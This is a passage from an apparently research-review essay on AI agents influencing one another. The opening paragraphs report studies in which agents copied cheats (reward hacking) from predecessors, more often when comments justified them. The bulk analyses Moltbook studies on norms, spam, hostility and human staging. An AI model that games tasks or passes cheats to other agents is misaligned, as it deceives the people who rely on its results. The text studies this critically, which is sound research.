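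But the factor changed as the programs passed from agent to agent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, it was 3.4 when comments justified the cheats and below 1 without such comments. Later agents added more of these comments, which also became more persuasive. A forecast based on cheats without comments would therefore have predicted that cheating would die out.

Which model copies most also depends on the set-up. With one of Hu and colleagues' two kinds of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied in 52% to 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%, whereas in Vaid's study the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't. The two studies used different models and different cheats, and Hu and colleagues' system prompt had no rule against cheating. Their chains also began with agents that had learned to cheat in training. No one has yet tested whether a team of ordinary agents that is honest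 at first would start cheating and pass the habit on for many generations.

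## Observation of agents on an open social platform

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the models, the prompts and the rewards. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, thousands of owners set up their own agents as they like. Observers can follow far more agents there than any laboratory has tested, but they can't see the agents' instructions or be sure who wrote a post.

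### How agents use Moltbook

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and the votes an agent receives add up to a score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also do other work, for example as personal assistants or programmers, and take part in Moltbook on the side.

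*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the usual set-up, which relies on a free program called OpenClaw. The owner specifies the agent's personality, interests and limits in a file called SOUL.md. Moltbook provides another file, SKILL.md, which explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as something the agent has done for its human. Every four hours or more, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent to look at recent posts and decide whether to write anything.

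An agent can carry memories from one visit to the next, so other agents' posts could have a lasting effect on it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) warns of this risk. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that some agents can also rewrite their own SOUL.md. It nevertheless describes agents as resistant to their surroundings and highly sensitive to edits to that file.

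More than a million agents registered in the first week (*The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, 2026), but most never wrote anything. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, found only 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by the end of July. New posts peaked in the second week and then declined, while the number of comments levelled off. Most accounts were short-lived. In March, Meta announced that it was buying the site and hiring its founders (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026).

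### Did agents change one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that results from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any change that would have happened anyway. They analysed 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from the platform's launch to 8 February. As in Ko and Geiping's study of debates, software converted each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the texts are.

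The average post across the whole society hardly changed after the first few days, but individual posts still differed widely from one another. The stable average is weak evidence of agreement, because an average over tens of thousands of posts stays steady whenever the mix of topics does. New phrases kept replacing old ones, and posts didn't cluster more tightly after the third day.

The tests on individual agents come closer to the definition. One asks whether agents learn from votes. For each run of ten posts, Li and colleagues picked out the most and least popular 30%, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

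net progress = change in distance to unpopular posts − change in distance to popular posts.

If the first distance rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and the second falls from 0.40 to 0.35, net progress is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. Across the real agents, net progress centred on zero, and randomly shuffling the votes gave almost the same distribution.

Another test compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post, using windows of about 20 posts. The agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. It also didn't move toward the site's average.

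These tests favour prolific accounts, since an agent that posted once at each four-hourly heartbeat would need almost a week to fill both 20-post windows. The random posts are also an imperfect comparison, because an agent may read many posts without commenting on them. The measures capture topics and wording, so they could miss a rule of conduct such as answering newcomers' questions.

Li and colleagues looked for influential accounts by calculating which agents attracted comments from other prominent agents. Fewer than ten stood out on any day, and they kept changing. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 (33%) received any comments, compared with 81% of all posts in the data, and only one received valid recommendations. With so few responses, the posts provide little evidence of what agents would have recommended.

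### Templates, upvotes and hostility

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *MoltNet* and reached a different conclusion. Their data cover 148,335 agents, 1,044,201 posts and 3,156,286 comments from 27 January to 28 February. They report that agents follow community norms and respond to rewards, and that hostility spreads between them.

To find norms, the researchers grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model read the ten most typical posts in each group. In 130 communities (69%), the model found a clear norm in at least one group. However, the most typical posts in a group of similar posts will nearly always look alike. Shared templates could also come from SKILL.md or from one owner running many agents, without any agent adopting a convention from another.

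The clearest template was a short piece of code for creating digital tokens. Posts of this kind made up 57.2% of all posts in the data, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Li and colleagues' study would have missed most of this uniformity because its data end on 8 February and exclude posts repeated more than 1,000 times.

In communities that weren't about tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the spam, of which 305 were complaints. The complaints resemble norm enforcement, but the study doesn't show that they made any agent stop spamming. Agents may also complain about spam because people often do so in the text that models learn from.

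The evidence that rewards encourage posting is weaker. For each agent, Feng and colleagues calculated the share of its posts that came after its most popular one. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with less. A share above half doesn't show that popularity encouraged posting, because an agent whose most popular post came early would make most of its posts after it anyway. Agents that keep posting also collect more karma, which could explain why the share was higher among those with the most.

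After an agent's most popular post, its posts also became less similar to its self-description. Similarity fell for 71% of 9,214 agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity was already falling over time, and the study did not compare this drop with the change around a randomly chosen date, which would have been a control similar to the shuffled votes Li and colleagues used. If the analysis included the token messages, they could account for much of the decline. Most agents had little persona to drift from, since 5.8% of posts passed a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings also pass.

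Hostile comments made up 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Agents may have copied the tone of the post, or some topics may provoke hostility from everyone. Most hostile comments got no reply, and comments were much less hostile than those on Reddit. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 of some 230,000 posts and suggest that fine-tuning may explain why it was so rare.

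### How much did people write?

Within days of the launch, agents appeared to be planning a secret language and to have founded Crustafarianism, a religion devoted to lobsters and moulting. Owners could have arranged all of this through the SOUL.md file or by telling an agent what to post. Ning Li recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, which let people post as any agent. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents.

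To estimate human involvement, Ning Li looked at the timing of 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give 1.16. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as signs of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

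These percentages probably understate autonomy. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, without human involvement, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if *p* is above three-quarters. The site also went offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent with 20 four-hour gaps between posts and one 44-hour gap would have a coefficient of 1.4 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the outage. The percentages could also overstate autonomy, because a person's instruction in SOUL.md can determine what an agent posts without affecting when it posts.

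Ning Li also traced six widely reported themes to the first agent that posted about them.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent's posts | Fall in share of posts after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | not classified | 3.9-fold |
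| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6-fold |

Ning Li concludes that people were behind the first four, but the timing evidence is weak. Only four of the first agents could be classified, and if each had a 15.3% chance of being autonomous, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them was. The declines after the outage don't identify human authors either, because "my human", a phrase from SKILL.md, declined more than Crustafarianism did.

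Ning Li treats the outage as a validation of the method, since owners had to log their agents back in. In the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to human operators returning first. But over the first few days the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% to 47.9%, and Li contradicts the first explanation by attributing this rise to scheduled agents returning first because they needed no new login.

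Other evidence is more direct. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that people used the security hole to stage a viral post about a secret language. In Ning Li's early data, four accounts that commented within seconds of each other wrote 32% of the comments, almost all on one day. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents on computers that are off at night would produce the same pattern. *Autoreflection* (2026) measures writing speed, which can rule out a person typing a post but not a person asking a model to write it. People clearly staged some of the striking content, but none of these methods reliably measures how much.

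### What changed over several months

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents from 27 January to 15 June. They focused on 30,076 agents that posted regularly. On their scale, identical texts have a distance of 0, and unrelated posts by two Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Texts by the same agent from one week were typically 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user.

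Agents' writing became less varied mainly because they repeated themselves. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own texts shrank by 0.013 per week, while the distance to the most similar texts by other agents shrank by only 0.0024 per week. Among the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% became more repetitive, but only 45% became more like their peers. Reddit users showed neither trend. Agents may repeat themselves because they read their own earlier posts, much as each agent in a transmission chain reads the previous text, or because their owners stop supplying new material.

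Many owners keep adjusting their agents. In a survey of 53 people whose agents were more distinctive than average, 94% had changed the agent's set-up and 66% did so at least weekly. One man had his agent discuss affordable food, then widened its subject to finance when it kept responding to the same things. An outside observer would think the agent had changed by itself or under the influence of its peers.

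The longest study, by Di Ciocco and colleagues, runs to 31 July and compares Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, when Reddit users could first create communities. Moltbook's communities differed less from one another than Reddit's did, and over time their content moved further from the topics in their names. This counts against the idea that communities developed increasingly distinct norms. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found human-like patterns in more than 4 million posts, such as a few agents and posts attracting most of the activity, but such patterns can arise without any shared rule of conduct.

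Moltbook text could also influence later models if developers train on it. Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Moltbook posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to 19%. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21%, so most of the drop was not due to agents having written the posts.

Other platforms have received less attention. Li and colleagues mention Chirper.ai, an older network with about 65,000 agents. EvoMap, where agents can share and inherit strategies, would be a better place to look for cultural evolution, because observers might be able to follow a strategy from one agent to the next.

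### Why agents adapted less than in experiments

Moltbook shows what happens when different models with different owners meet in actual use, including events no laboratory study planned for, such as 356,389 token messages in a day. But agents choose what to comment on and owners change their instructions, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that agents influenced each other. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) could isolate influence because it assigned peers at random. Observers of Moltbook also can't measure drift as defined here, because they don't know how the same agents would behave alone. The stability of individual agents may come from SOUL.md as much as from the model's training.

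Agents in naming games converged within a few dozen rounds, but Moltbook's agents mostly didn't. One of several possible reasons is that agents gain nothing by agreeing on Moltbook, except in cases like the tokens, where a message had to follow a fixed format. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a random half of the agents a task that requires a shared label, such as finding one another's posts.

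Agents also have weak exposure to one another. In Ning Li's data, 86% of first contacts between agents came from new posts with few votes, and only about 1% of comment links were mutual. In the simulations of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old", groups in which each agent had four neighbours agreed only if those neighbours stayed the same. An experimental feed could test the effect of stable contact by showing some agents the same 20 accounts every day and others a changing set of strangers.

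Memory and prompts may also affect whether agents converge on shared conventions. A naming-game prompt lists the agent's recent meetings and their outcomes, while an agent on Moltbook may keep no record of what it read. Giving such a list to randomly chosen agents would show whether forgetting prevents convergence. Replacing each SOUL.md with the same short sentence would show how much the owners' varied instructions prevent it.

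Agents may also be poor at learning norms by watching. In *NormGym* (2026), their beliefs about a community's rules improved most after they broke a rule themselves, less after they saw others break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Agents on Moltbook mostly read and comment, and general complaints about spam may never reach the offenders. Researchers could object directly to some agents that break a rule and compare their later posts with those of offenders that received no objection.

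Researchers could run all these tests on a private copy of the site, with each model also running alone as a baseline. If agents began to converge once they repeatedly met the same partners, their apparent inertia on Moltbook would be due more to the site's feed than to the models.
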